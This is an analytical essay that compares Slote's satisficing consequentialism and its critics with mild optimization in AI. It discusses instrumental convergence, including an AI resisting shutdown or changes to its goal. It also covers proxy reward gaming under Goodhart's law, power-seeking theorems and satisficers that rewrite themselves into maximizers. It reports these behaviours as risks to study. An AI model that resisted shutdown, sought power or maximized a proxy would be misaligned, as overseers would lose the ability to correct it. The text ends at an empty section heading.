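# Satisficing consequentialism and mild optimization as alternatives to maximizing AI

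## Why critics fear an AI that maximizes a utilitarian goal

Act-consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, judges consequences by total well-being, and in the classical version an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries over whether people should live by this theory, but the worry about machines is newer. A person who tries to maximize total well-being is constrained by limited power and many other attachments, but a very capable AI with the same goal might have neither constraint. Some critics therefore want to replace "the best" with "good enough". In ethics, the idea goes back to Michael Slote's satisficing consequentialism (1984). In AI research, it is called mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without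 trying to get the highest achievable score.

The AI literature describes the problem using decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks as better. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (An action with a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of one worth −50 has an expected utility of 4.) A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. The numbers can stand for anything, including happiness. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes a programmer who wants such an AI to promote happiness and so has to find a utility function that captures it. An AI has a utilitarian target if its goal is to produce as much total well-being as possible.

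Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning brings utilitarian reasoning with it, even if designers don't intend it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Roff compares reward to pleasure in Bentham's ethics, a signal with no moral content of its own that indicates which act is best, and concludes that a reinforcement learner is akin to a hedonistic act-utilitarian. The parallel holds for the maximizing but is weaker for the content of the goal. A utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure equally, whereas a program's reward may depend only on winning at chess. Roff's own example of act-utilitarian reasoning, a person who jumps a queue for the sake of their own time and pleasure, looks more like egoism. Reinforcement learning therefore commits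 a designer to a consequentialist way of choosing actions, but not to a particular way of valuing the consequences.

Critics of an AI with a utilitarian target have three different dangers in mind:

- **Ruthless means:** the goal is right, but maximizing it tramples individuals whenever the total rises.
- **No stopping point:** more resources always buy a little more expected utility, so the agent never has reason to stop.
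- **Wrong target:** the goal is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and maximizing it finds the cases where it errs.

A better-written goal would cure Wrong target and leave Ruthless means exactly where it was.

### Ruthless means

Bostrom's book considers an AI that adopts hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Such an AI might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organized to run computations that amount to pleasant experiences. Simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die" (Bostrom, quoted in Haggstrom 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends II*). In this scenario, the AI follows the theory correctly and the programmers have made no mistake in implementing it.

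Bostrom suggests a compromise in which everything except the Milky Way is turned into hedonium, and that one galaxy is kept for humans and animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure, so the fraction lost is tiny. Haggstrom replies that the fraction is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. To a utilitarian, that would be far worse than every wrong ever committed on Earth. Haggstrom shares the intuitive preference for the preserve, and denies only that someone who places great weight on utilitarian morality can choose it. I think the objection succeeds against a theory that demands the best, so anyone who wants the preserve needs a theory that permits less than the best, which Slote tried to supply.

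Hedonium is an extreme case of a problem that arises whenever one party converts resources into well-being much better than another. Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* raises the possibility that some digital minds could be utility monsters.

Utilitarians reply that a correct theory would count these harms. Death, fear and broken trust all lower well-being, so an AI that ignored them would be a bad utilitarian. Roff gives John Stuart Mill's version, in which a utilitarian may not pursue one pleasure by depriving mankind of a good, and rights themselves rest on general utility. The reply works against many stories of AI harm. An AI that poisons a river to raise factory output has left something out of its sum, which is a case of Wrong target. The reply fails against hedonium,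 because there the sum includes every human death and the pleasure outweighs them all. A utilitarian can still consistently hold that the larger total is better and that our reluctance is a bias in our own favour, but anyone who takes that position concedes that the AI would do what the critics fear.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that there is a correct moral theory. The argument draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Ranking by total well-being leads to the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 have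 a total of 1,000 billion units, while two trillion people at level 1 have twice that. Ranking by average well-being avoids this result but leads to the Sadistic Conclusion: adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people who are slightly less happy than everyone else, because the larger group lowers the average more.

The proof builds a cycle in which the principles that rule out the six conclusions together require a second world to be at least as good as the first, a third at least as good as the second, and so on, but also require the first to be better than the last. No assignment of numbers to worlds can satisfy all of these requirements. Eckersley infers that high-stakes AI systems should not have a utility function in the strict sense, and proposes rankings that leave some worlds uncompared or have probabilities attached. But if a system uses probabilities,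 a four-step cycle still forces it to assign at least one principle a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and keep the total view. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while ethicists disagree so widely. However, the theorem is about the ranking, not how an agent chooses from it. An agent that settled for "good enough" could hold the same ranking, including the Repugnant Conclusion, but a maximizer would seek out the two trillion.

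### No stopping point

Total well-being has no upper limit. However much an AI has achieved, it could use the energy of another star to support more happy minds, and a maximizer has no reason to leave that star alone. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents a general form of this worry, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include staying in operation and preventing changes to one's own final goal. An AI could therefore resist being switched off even if it did not value its survival for its own sake.

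A modest goal does not obviously help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, it can still raise its expected utility by becoming more certain of the count, so it keeps building the means to check. Eckersley considers this failure easy to avoid, for instance by rounding the estimated probability of success or slightly penalizing the agent for each further action. Neither fix does much about open-ended goals, for which Eckersley offers the "totalitarian convergence conjecture", which holds that powerful agents with certain, ever-increasing, open-ended objectives will in almost all cases try to disable or disempower other agents, since those agents may get in the way. The conjecture is unproven, and Eckersley admits that the words "almost all" need further specification.

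The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, considers these fears parochial. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that stories of AI conquest project the psychology of dominant males onto machines. Bostrom agrees with the first point. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The argument from convergence doesn't require a desire for power, only a goal that more power would serve. Pinker's objection is stronger if he means that designers can choose other goals. *Superintelligence 12* mentions that short time horizons and goals that are easy to fulfil would make large investments in infrastructure less attractive, but a utilitarian goal has neither feature.

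### Wrong target

Suppose programmers want an AI to make people happy but can't measure happiness, so they give it the goal of making people smile. The AI then manipulates people's facial muscles to produce smiles. According to Bostrom, a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand what the programmers meant but would still pursue smiles because that is its goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes it hard.

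In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives a simple example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability, which is the probability that it is a good answer, and a spurious score for some feature that raters happen to reward. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

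| Answer | True acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward | Probability before optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Before optimization, the proxy looks sound. The model gives the third answer only about once in fifty tries, so tests on typical outputs would rarely include it. The proxy ranks the first two answers correctly, and mean acceptability is 0.743. A maximizer picks the third answer, which is the worst, and acceptability drops to 0.4.

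In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that one error in an AI's values can be enough to make maximization disastrous. In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains crash, at 0. The AI's values match on the first three states, but it values the crash at 1.0. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, a test that lets through even one wrongly valued state can let through a utility function whose maximization leads to the worst outcome. The proof establishes that this can happen, but not how likely a real training process is to put its one error in the worst place.

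Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a capable enough agent will normally cause disaster. In their model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy for it. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximizes the expected proxy reward. The paper calls an objective "consequentialist" if it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about.

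Their definition of catastrophe sets a threshold between two baselines and counts performance below it as catastrophic. The first baseline is the value of acting with no information. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. They expect this to be far worse, because a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. In this model, catastrophe comes from competent pursuit of the wrong goal rather than from random behaviour.

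The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a proxy must carry if maximizing it is to stay above the threshold:

*bits required ≥ D / p*

Here *p* is a fully informed agent's best chance, averaged over environments, of bringing about any one specified outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between two probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by *p* because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer must in effect supply a list of about 1/*p* of them. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

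Those figures are illustrations, and they seem to me too pessimistic. By the paper's own calculation, the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent from one outcome to the next, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad gives the agent no information about a blackout in another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into kinds that share a reward, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a kind. The paper's argument that *p* would stay small depends on assuming that all outcomes of a kind are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. If some broad and recognizable kind, such as "things go on much as before", is nearly always attainable, then *p* is close to 1 and the multiplier disappears.

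In the model, the agent also maximizes a proxy that is fixed once, in advance. Developers train today's language models on proxies, typically scores fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, but the deployed systems do not explicitly maximize a utilitarian target or any other consequentialist objective.

The paper's other main result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. It concerns an agent that is penalized for straying from the harmless uninformed policies. They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some penalty strength will let the agent do better than the uninformed baseline, provided only that some of the uninformed policies might turn out better than others.

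The three answers follow this pattern. In Gans's model, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so a large λ keeps the model close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, mean acceptability rises from 0.743 to 0.82. At 0.04 it reaches 0.86, because the model has nearly stopped giving the second answer and has hardly begun to favour the third. At 0.005 it has fallen to 0.55, and it approaches 0.4 as λ shrinks further. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for a suitable proxy but gives no method for finding it. The proxy reward doesn't help to find it either, because it keeps rising as acceptability falls towards 0.4.

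## Slote's satisficing consequentialism and the objections to it

Act-consequentialism usually claims both that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences and that only the best available consequences are good enough. In "Satisficing Consequentialism", a 1984 symposium paper, Michael Slote pointed out that someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. An act can then be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent knew of an alternative with better ones. Slote thought this would bring consequentialism closer to ordinary moral opinion, which does not hold that people who do a lot of good act wrongly just because they could have done more.

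### Knowingly taking less than the best

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for a way of deciding with limited time and information. Simon's decision-maker sets a satisfactory level, looks through the options one at a time, and stops at the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might take the first fair offer, because holding out for a higher one takes time and money. Satisficing can also reduce the calculation needed. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, describes a gambler at a racetrack who can keep $10 or bet it on one of two horses. A maximizer has to weight every possible payoff by its probability, but a gambler content with $10 can keep the money without considering probabilities.

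A house seller who stops looking for a better offer because the search would probably cost more than it brought in is still trying to maximize net gain. Slote's satisficer, by contrast, may turn down an option they know is better and could take without extra effort or expense, because another option is good enough.

One of Slote's illustrations is a fairy tale in which the hero is granted a wish as a reward and asks for a pot of gold, or for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life. The hero could just as easily have asked for more. Readers don't usually think this irrational, and such a wish is rarely criticized in fairy tales, even though they are full of lessons about human folly. Other cases concern benevolence. A resort hotel manager offers a free cabin to a family whose car has broken down outside and who can't afford to stay. The manager goes down the list of empty cabins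 and picks the first that is in good repair and large enough, without checking whether a better one is available. In another case, a doctor does a great deal of good working among the sick in India but could do more elsewhere. Slote thinks neither the manager nor the doctor has done anything wrong.

The cases vary in how well they support satisficing. The hotel manager saves time by stopping early, which Simon could have explained, and the doctor may have ties to India that would make another posting a sacrifice. The wish comes closest to a pure example of satisficing, but a reader may suspect that a vast fortune would not make the family any happier, which would make the pot of gold the best choice.

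Slote prefers to define "enough" comparatively, as some percentage or other mathematical function of the best the agent could bring about. If the standard were 80 percent and the agent could save a hundred lives, saving eighty would be enough. Saving the other twenty would be praiseworthy and beyond what duty requires, or "supererogatory". Under maximizing act-consequentialism, no act can be supererogatory, because the best act is already the agent's duty. Slote's view makes such acts possible by lowering the minimum that duty requires. It sets no upper limit, so an agent who always does the best available thing never acts wrongly under it.

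### Pettit's reply

Philip Pettit, Slote's respondent in the symposium, accepted that people often have good reason to satisfice. It saves computation, and a habit of moderation may serve someone better over a lifetime than constant striving for more. But these reasons depend on the results of satisficing as a policy, so a maximizer can accept them. Pettit objected to satisficing when no such reason applies. Suppose an agent has compared two options, judges one of them better, and could take either with equal ease. Any reason to choose the worse option is at least as strong a reason to choose the better one. Pettit argued that choosing the worse option would therefore be irrational.

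In a Tanner Lecture, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote conceded that his views must "at first seem bizarre and implausible" against the philosophical tradition, but defended them with further examples from ordinary life. Tucker (2017) later distinguished two kinds of people whom the debate tends to conflate. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because getting more would mean giving up something else she cares about. Suzy doesn't much care about getting as much as she can, and a good enough option gives her what she really wants. Pettit's argument doesn't apply to Mary, since she has a countervailing reason. It works against Suzy only if anyone who sees that an option is better thereby has a reason to want it that she cannot reasonably disregard, which Slote denied.

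Slote's position is easier to hold for a person's own good than for other people's. The hero who asks for one pot of gold gives up only a benefit to his own household. But suppose the hotel manager has the keys to two free cabins in hand, knows the family would be happier in one of them, and gives them the other. The family bears the loss, and the fact that their cabin is good enough seems a poor reason for giving it to them.

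### Two meanings of "good enough"

Slote's writings contain claims of two sorts about what counts as enough, which Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, separates. Absolute-level satisficing sets a fixed threshold of goodness. Comparative satisficing asks for an outcome reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve. Suppose the absolute threshold is 50, and the comparative standard is 80 percent of the largest improvement available:

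| Present level | Best attainable level | Level required by the absolute standard | Level required by the comparative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 52 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 60 | 90 | No improvement required | 84 |

The absolute standard is as strict as maximizing when things are bad and will stay bad whatever the agent does. It requires no improvement when things are already good, whereas the comparative standard still requires most of the improvement the agent could make.

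Hurka finds the absolute version attractive when the good is happiness. In another of Slote's examples, someone who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free chocolate bar but is content without it. It seems implausible that this person acts wrongly by staying put, or that a bystander is obliged to fetch the bar. The comparative version does worse, because it implies that someone who could relieve all of another person's agony without sacrificing anything does no wrong by relieving only a reasonable percentage of it. Hurka also doubts that either version suits goods such as knowledge and achievement. Bach could have passed any ordinary threshold of musical achievement with little effort, but it seems wrong to conclude that he had no duty to develop his talent further.

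The pain example counts heavily against Slote's preferred standard, because under a percentage rule, relieving the last fifth of someone's agony is optional. Absolute-level satisficing avoids that result as long as people in agony are below the threshold.

### Bradley's objection

Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (*Utilitas*, 2006) shows that the absolute version has a serious fault of its own. Suppose that an outcome worth +20 is good enough, and that an outcome worth +100 will come about if the agent does nothing. The agent intervenes to prevent the +100 outcome and brings about +20 instead. This is permissible because +20 meets the threshold. Bradley calls it the gratuitous prevention of goodness, "gratuitous" because the agent has no reason for it. Satisficing looked harmless in the chocolate example because the agent merely failed to add something to a good situation,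 whereas Bradley's agent makes an effort to prevent a better outcome.

Moving the threshold doesn't help. If it is 90, the agent may get up and reduce +100 to +90. If "enough" means 80 percent of the best, the agent may reduce it to +80, and if it means within a fixed amount of the best, the agent may destroy exactly that amount. A version that asks whether each individual is doing well enough lets the agent drag very happy people down to the minimum. These counterexamples work because the versions look only at the value of outcomes, which doesn't show whether the agent was sparing some effort or spoiling things for no reason. Any satisficing view has to permit some outcome worse than the best, so one can describe a case in which the best outcome would come about by itself and the agent steps in to produce the worse, permitted one.

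Bradley also discusses a percentile version, which he attributes to Peter Vallentyne. It ranks the agent's alternatives from best to worst and permits any act in a given top percentage. With ten alternatives and a cut-off of 20 percent, the second-best act is permissible however much worse it is than the best. If sitting still yields +100 and the second-best act, getting up, yields +20, the agent may get up. The verdict also depends on how one counts alternatives. If sitting still with folded arms and sitting still with crossed legs count separately, they fill both permitted places and getting up becomes wrong, although nothing morally important has changed.

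Tim Mulgan had earlier raised the same difficulty with a more alarming example. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. A bystander could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, but instead shoots an innocent man, Bob, so that his body stops it. This saves nine lives on balance, 90 percent of the best result, so a satisficer with a 90 percent standard must permit the killing. A maximizing consequentialist might also have to condone a murder in some cases, but could reply that it led to the best result. The satisficer can't say this about Bob's killing, because the sandbag would have saved all ten people without killing anyone.

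One version that Bradley formulates, based on a suggestion by Garrett Cullity, does avoid gratuitous prevention. It lets an agent settle for a good enough outcome only if the better alternatives would require some self-sacrifice. Bradley rejects it because a self-interested reason, though enough to keep the act from being gratuitous, may be far too weak to justify the loss to others. Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) tries to repair this version by requiring the sacrifice to be significant compared with what is at stake, but offers no precise way to measure significance.

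Bradley notes that Slote had by then given up satisficing consequentialism. Few have since defended the view in its original form. Most of those who want to save it have followed Cullity in making permission to do less than the best depend on what doing the best would demand of the agent.

### Chappell's limit on effort

Richard Yetter Chappell proposed in a blog post, *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), that "enough" should describe the agent's effort. His *Willpower Satisficing* develops the idea in detail. Let X be the most willpower that an agent can be morally required to exert in a given situation. An act is permissible if no alternative would do more good while requiring no more willpower than X, or than the act itself if the act requires more than X. The agent therefore maximizes within a limit on willpower, and anyone who volunteers to exceed the limit has to use the extra effort efficiently.

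Chappell's rule deals with Bradley's case because sitting still takes no more willpower than getting up and does more good, so getting up is wrong. It also deals with a case from Joe Horton, in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. An agent can save one or both, but either way must let both arms be crushed. Most people think it permissible to do nothing, but wrong to make the sacrifice and save only one child. A rule that only set a minimum, and set it low enough to permit saving none, would also permit saving one, since that is better. Chappell's rule forbids saving only one, because saving both takes the same effort.

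Chappell measures burdens by willpower rather than loss of welfare. Giving a large part of your savings to an effective charity is harder than letting the same transfer go through after waking up to find that you scheduled it while sleepwalking, even though the financial loss is the same. Similarly, exercise can be hard for a lazy person to start even when it is good for them on the whole.

The limit on willpower, X, depends on a separate theory of blame. It is the amount of willpower a given agent must be ready to use to show adequate concern for others. X is higher for a selfish person than for a kind one, because the selfish person needs more willpower to behave decently. If someone has to resist a malicious urge to spoil things for others, X rises as far as needed to overcome it.

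Chappell's rule allows leeway only for human weakness, so an agent without such weakness gets none. If maximizing the good takes someone no effort, the rule requires that person to maximize. Chappell accepts this result, and also thinks that maximizing consequentialism is correct about one sense of "ought", the sense concerned with what an agent has most reason to do. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell argues more generally that the main insights of maximizing and satisficing views are compatible. Chappell is therefore much closer to Pettit on the question that divided Slote and Pettit.

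Chappell's rule is also stricter than Slote would have liked. Training for a marathon takes willpower that could have gone into helping others, so the rule seems to forbid it. Chappell regards this as the most serious objection, and replies tentatively that a lifelong policy of giving up every personal project might take enormous willpower. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), points out that the rule also makes it morally wrong to pick lemonade from a vending machine when cola would be slightly more enjoyable and no harder to get. Chappell's reply doesn't cover this case.

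It is unclear whether the repaired view is still consequentialist. Mulgan doubted that effort could give a consequentialist any reason to permit a worse outcome. Under Chappell's rule, two people could face the same options with the same results, and one could be obliged to do what the other may decline to do, simply because the other finds it harder, even if that difference in difficulty affects no one's welfare. Slote gave up the requirement to do what is best in order to keep the claim that rightness depends only on consequences. Chappell restores much of the maximizing but weakens that claim.

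### Slater's objection and the ratio of good to burden

Slater's main complaint is that Chappell's rule still permits murder. It requires efficiency only at the level of effort the agent has chosen, so a slightly harder option can drop out of consideration even if it is vastly better. Suppose that morality demands no effort in some situation, and the agent has three options:

| Option | Effort | Good done |
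|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Help badly | 5 | 10 |
| Help well | 5.1 | 10,000 |

All three are permissible, because each does the most good possible for its effort. But "help badly" could stand for shooting Bob, and "help well" for pushing a sandbag, which takes very slightly more effort. A defender could reply that people would blame anyone unwilling to push a sandbag, so the limit on required effort must be high enough to cover it. Slater therefore returns to the collapsing building, where helping demands such a great sacrifice that doing nothing seems permissible. In this version, saving the second child also means catching the child's cold, which makes that option slightly harder. Chappell's rule then permits an agent who has already accepted the loss of both arms to leave the second child to die. Chappell does write that a small extra effort should be obligatory when a huge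 amount of good depends on it, but the rule does not guarantee this above the limit.

A natural amendment is to require the best result at *roughly* the chosen level of effort. Slater objects with an example about donations. Suppose that £50 saves a child, each further pound adds some trivial benefit, and £100 saves a second child. A donor regards anything from £50 to £99 as about the same effort, but £100 as noticeably more. If the donor has to look only once for a better option at a similar level, the rule recommends £99, even though one more pound would save the second child. If the donor has to look again from each new level, small steps can add up to an enormous sacrifice, which satisficing was supposed to prevent.

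Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, traces these troubles to the fixed limit on burdens and replaces it with a ratio. To compare an option *b* with a better but more burdensome option *a*, one divides the additional good by the additional burden:

*ratio = (good of a − good of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)*

Option *b* is wrong if the ratio reaches a set threshold. It is also wrong if some alternative does more good at an equal or smaller burden, which deals with Bradley's case. If the threshold is 5,000, helping badly in the table is wrong, because moving from it to helping well adds 9,990 units of good for 0.1 units of effort, a ratio of 99,900. Doing nothing is permissible, because moving from it to helping well has a ratio of only about 1,960, and both results match ordinary judgement.

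Weber has two further arguments against a fixed limit. Suppose someone with a spare bouquet could carry it through bad weather to an elderly neighbour, who would enjoy it a little. The burden falls under any sensible limit, so Chappell's rule makes the trip obligatory, though hardly anyone would blame them for staying at home. Now suppose someone stuck on a railway track could avoid being crushed only by blowing up a train full of passengers. Refraining means certain death, a heavier burden than any sensible limit would allow, yet it seems obligatory. The ratio gives the expected answer in both cases because it weighs the burden against what is at stake.

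The drawback is that morality's demands no longer have an upper limit. If giving €50 to save one life is obligatory and each further €50 saves another, every later payment seems obligatory too, because the ratio is the same, until the donor has nothing left. Weber replies that money matters more to people as they run short of it, so each payment burdens the donor more than the last and the ratio falls. The demands then grow more slowly, but a rich donor could still owe a great deal before they stopped. Weber accepts that there is no absolute limit, whereas Slote and Chappell both wanted to temper such demands.

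The ratio also has a problem that Slater had raised for a similar proposal. Suppose an agent can reach either the sandbag or the gun only by a path on which she will lose both legs. She hates Bob so much that walking towards the sandbag would take vastly more willpower than walking towards the gun. The additional good of sparing Bob, divided by that additional effort, may fall below the threshold, in which case she is permitted to shoot him. Weber's formula gives the same result if burdens are measured in willpower, because it divides in the same way. A defender could refuse to count effort that comes from malice, much as Chappell raises the limit for malicious agents. But the rightness of her act would then depend on why she finds the alternative hard, even if the consequences were the same.

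## AI agents that aim at a threshold or a target level

A powerful AI with a modest goal may still do far too much, whereas Slote's critics complained that a person who settles for "good enough" may do too little. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose user asks it to paint one car pink. The user wants it to paint the car and stop, but it is surprisingly hard to write a rule for choosing actions that has this result.

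### One pink car

The simplest idea is to cap the utility function. An outcome has utility 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the agent still maximizes expected utility, which is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. Like the agent whose goal was only ten paperclips, it can always raise that probability a little more. It might add another coat of paint, guard the car, or paint a few thousand spares in case something happens to the original. Eckersley's remedy of rounding the probability would stop this, because 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00, but an agent that ignores such differences is in effect using a threshold.

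Suppose the designers give the agent an explicit threshold, so that it may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Painting the car with an ordinary brush passes, so the agent may stop there. So does a plan that reaches 0.99999999 by devoting a continent's industry to protecting the car. The same leeway that let Bradley's satisficer do too little for no reason lets this agent do far more than the task needs. The agent's behavior depends on how it picks among the plans that pass, which the threshold doesn't specify. A program that tries simple plans first will probably settle on the brush. A program that sorts all plans by expected utility and takes the top one also obeys the rule, and may be just as easy to write.

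An agent with a threshold on expected utility can also accept long shots that an agent with capped utility would reject. Suppose an agent values each additional paperclip equally and needs an expected total of at least nine. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, so it meets the threshold, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would reject the gamble and make nine.

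### Becoming a maximizer

The third way for the pink-car agent to go wrong is to hand the job to something else. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. The argument rests on an inequality, in which *E* stands for expected value:

*E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)*

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected *U*, while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes takes one with a lower expected *U*. So if a satisficer could meet its threshold through some complicated strategy, it could also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer, which would then make the remaining decisions. This may be easier for an agent that can edit its own code. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. He concludes that we should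 assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have very carefully blocked every variant of this self-modification.

The title is stronger than the inequality supports. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that an agent might not meet its threshold if it stays a satisficer, and a commenter, BruceyB, gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the ten and expect a total of 9, so Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

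Sally has to rewrite herself because her target of nine is the highest expected total anyone could achieve in this game. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. She could also avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the coin toss, including the refusal of the nine. Armstrong took this to show that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer, but it can still choose among strategies when several clear the threshold. The argument therefore shows that satisficers are *allowed* to become maximizers, and that a demanding target can force them to.

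Satisficing can still cause trouble merely by permitting an agent to build a maximizer. Arbital uses two terms to describe this problem. A way of choosing is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve of only that way. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer would approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer. Maximizing is usually stable, since a maximizer would expect to end up with less utility if it turned itself into a satisficer.

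Banning self-modification would not ensure that the agent's effects stay mild. The agent could still build a separate maximizer or put a maximizing step into one part of its planning. It could also set up a simpler device that keeps pushing part of the world towards a fixed state, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The Arbital article describes as an open problem how to find a rule under which building an equally mild agent counts as mild but building a system that optimizes harder does not, even when that system takes little effort to build.

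### What "tend to seek power" means

Armstrong's satisficer becomes dangerous by changing into something else, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that satisficers have a worrying tendency to seek power even if they don't change. They use "seeking power" to mean moving to states from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals, which usually involves staying alive and keeping options open.

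Their introductory example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. Suppose the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer picks the ending worth 10, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5.

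| Utility of death | Number of orders | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The general theorem compares a small set of options, *A*, with a larger set, *B*, that contains *n* copies of *A*. In this example, *A* is death, *B* is the two endings with fruit, and *n* is 2. Take any utility function and consider every way of reassigning its values to the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the assignments that make the agent more likely to choose from *B* than from *A* outnumber those that do the reverse by at least *n* to one. For the maximizer, four assignments make *B* more likely and two make *A* more likely. For the satisficer, two make *B* more likely, none make *A* more likely, and four make them equally likely. "Tend to" therefore refers to a count of possible goals. It does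 not mean that an agent with a particular goal will probably seek power, or that its behaviour drifts towards power over time.

The theorem covers maximizing, satisficing, and choosing the best of a few randomly drawn options. It also covers Boltzmann choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen, and a uniform version of quantilizing, Jessica Taylor's method of choosing at random among the better options. More generally, it applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the swaps that turn *A* into parts of *B* leave the full set of options unchanged. It doesn't apply to a program that does the same thing whatever goal its designers enter.

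The length of that list is a reason to interpret the result cautiously. The list even includes deliberately *minimizing* utility. A program that ignores utility and picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three, the same rate as the maximizer and the satisficer averaged over the six orders. The theorem depends on more endings requiring survival than death, and designers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities among the endings. Turner and Tadepalli say that they have not proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power against human interests. Still, the result counts against the hope that lowering an agent's standard is enough to remove the tendency to seek power.

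### Aiming at a level

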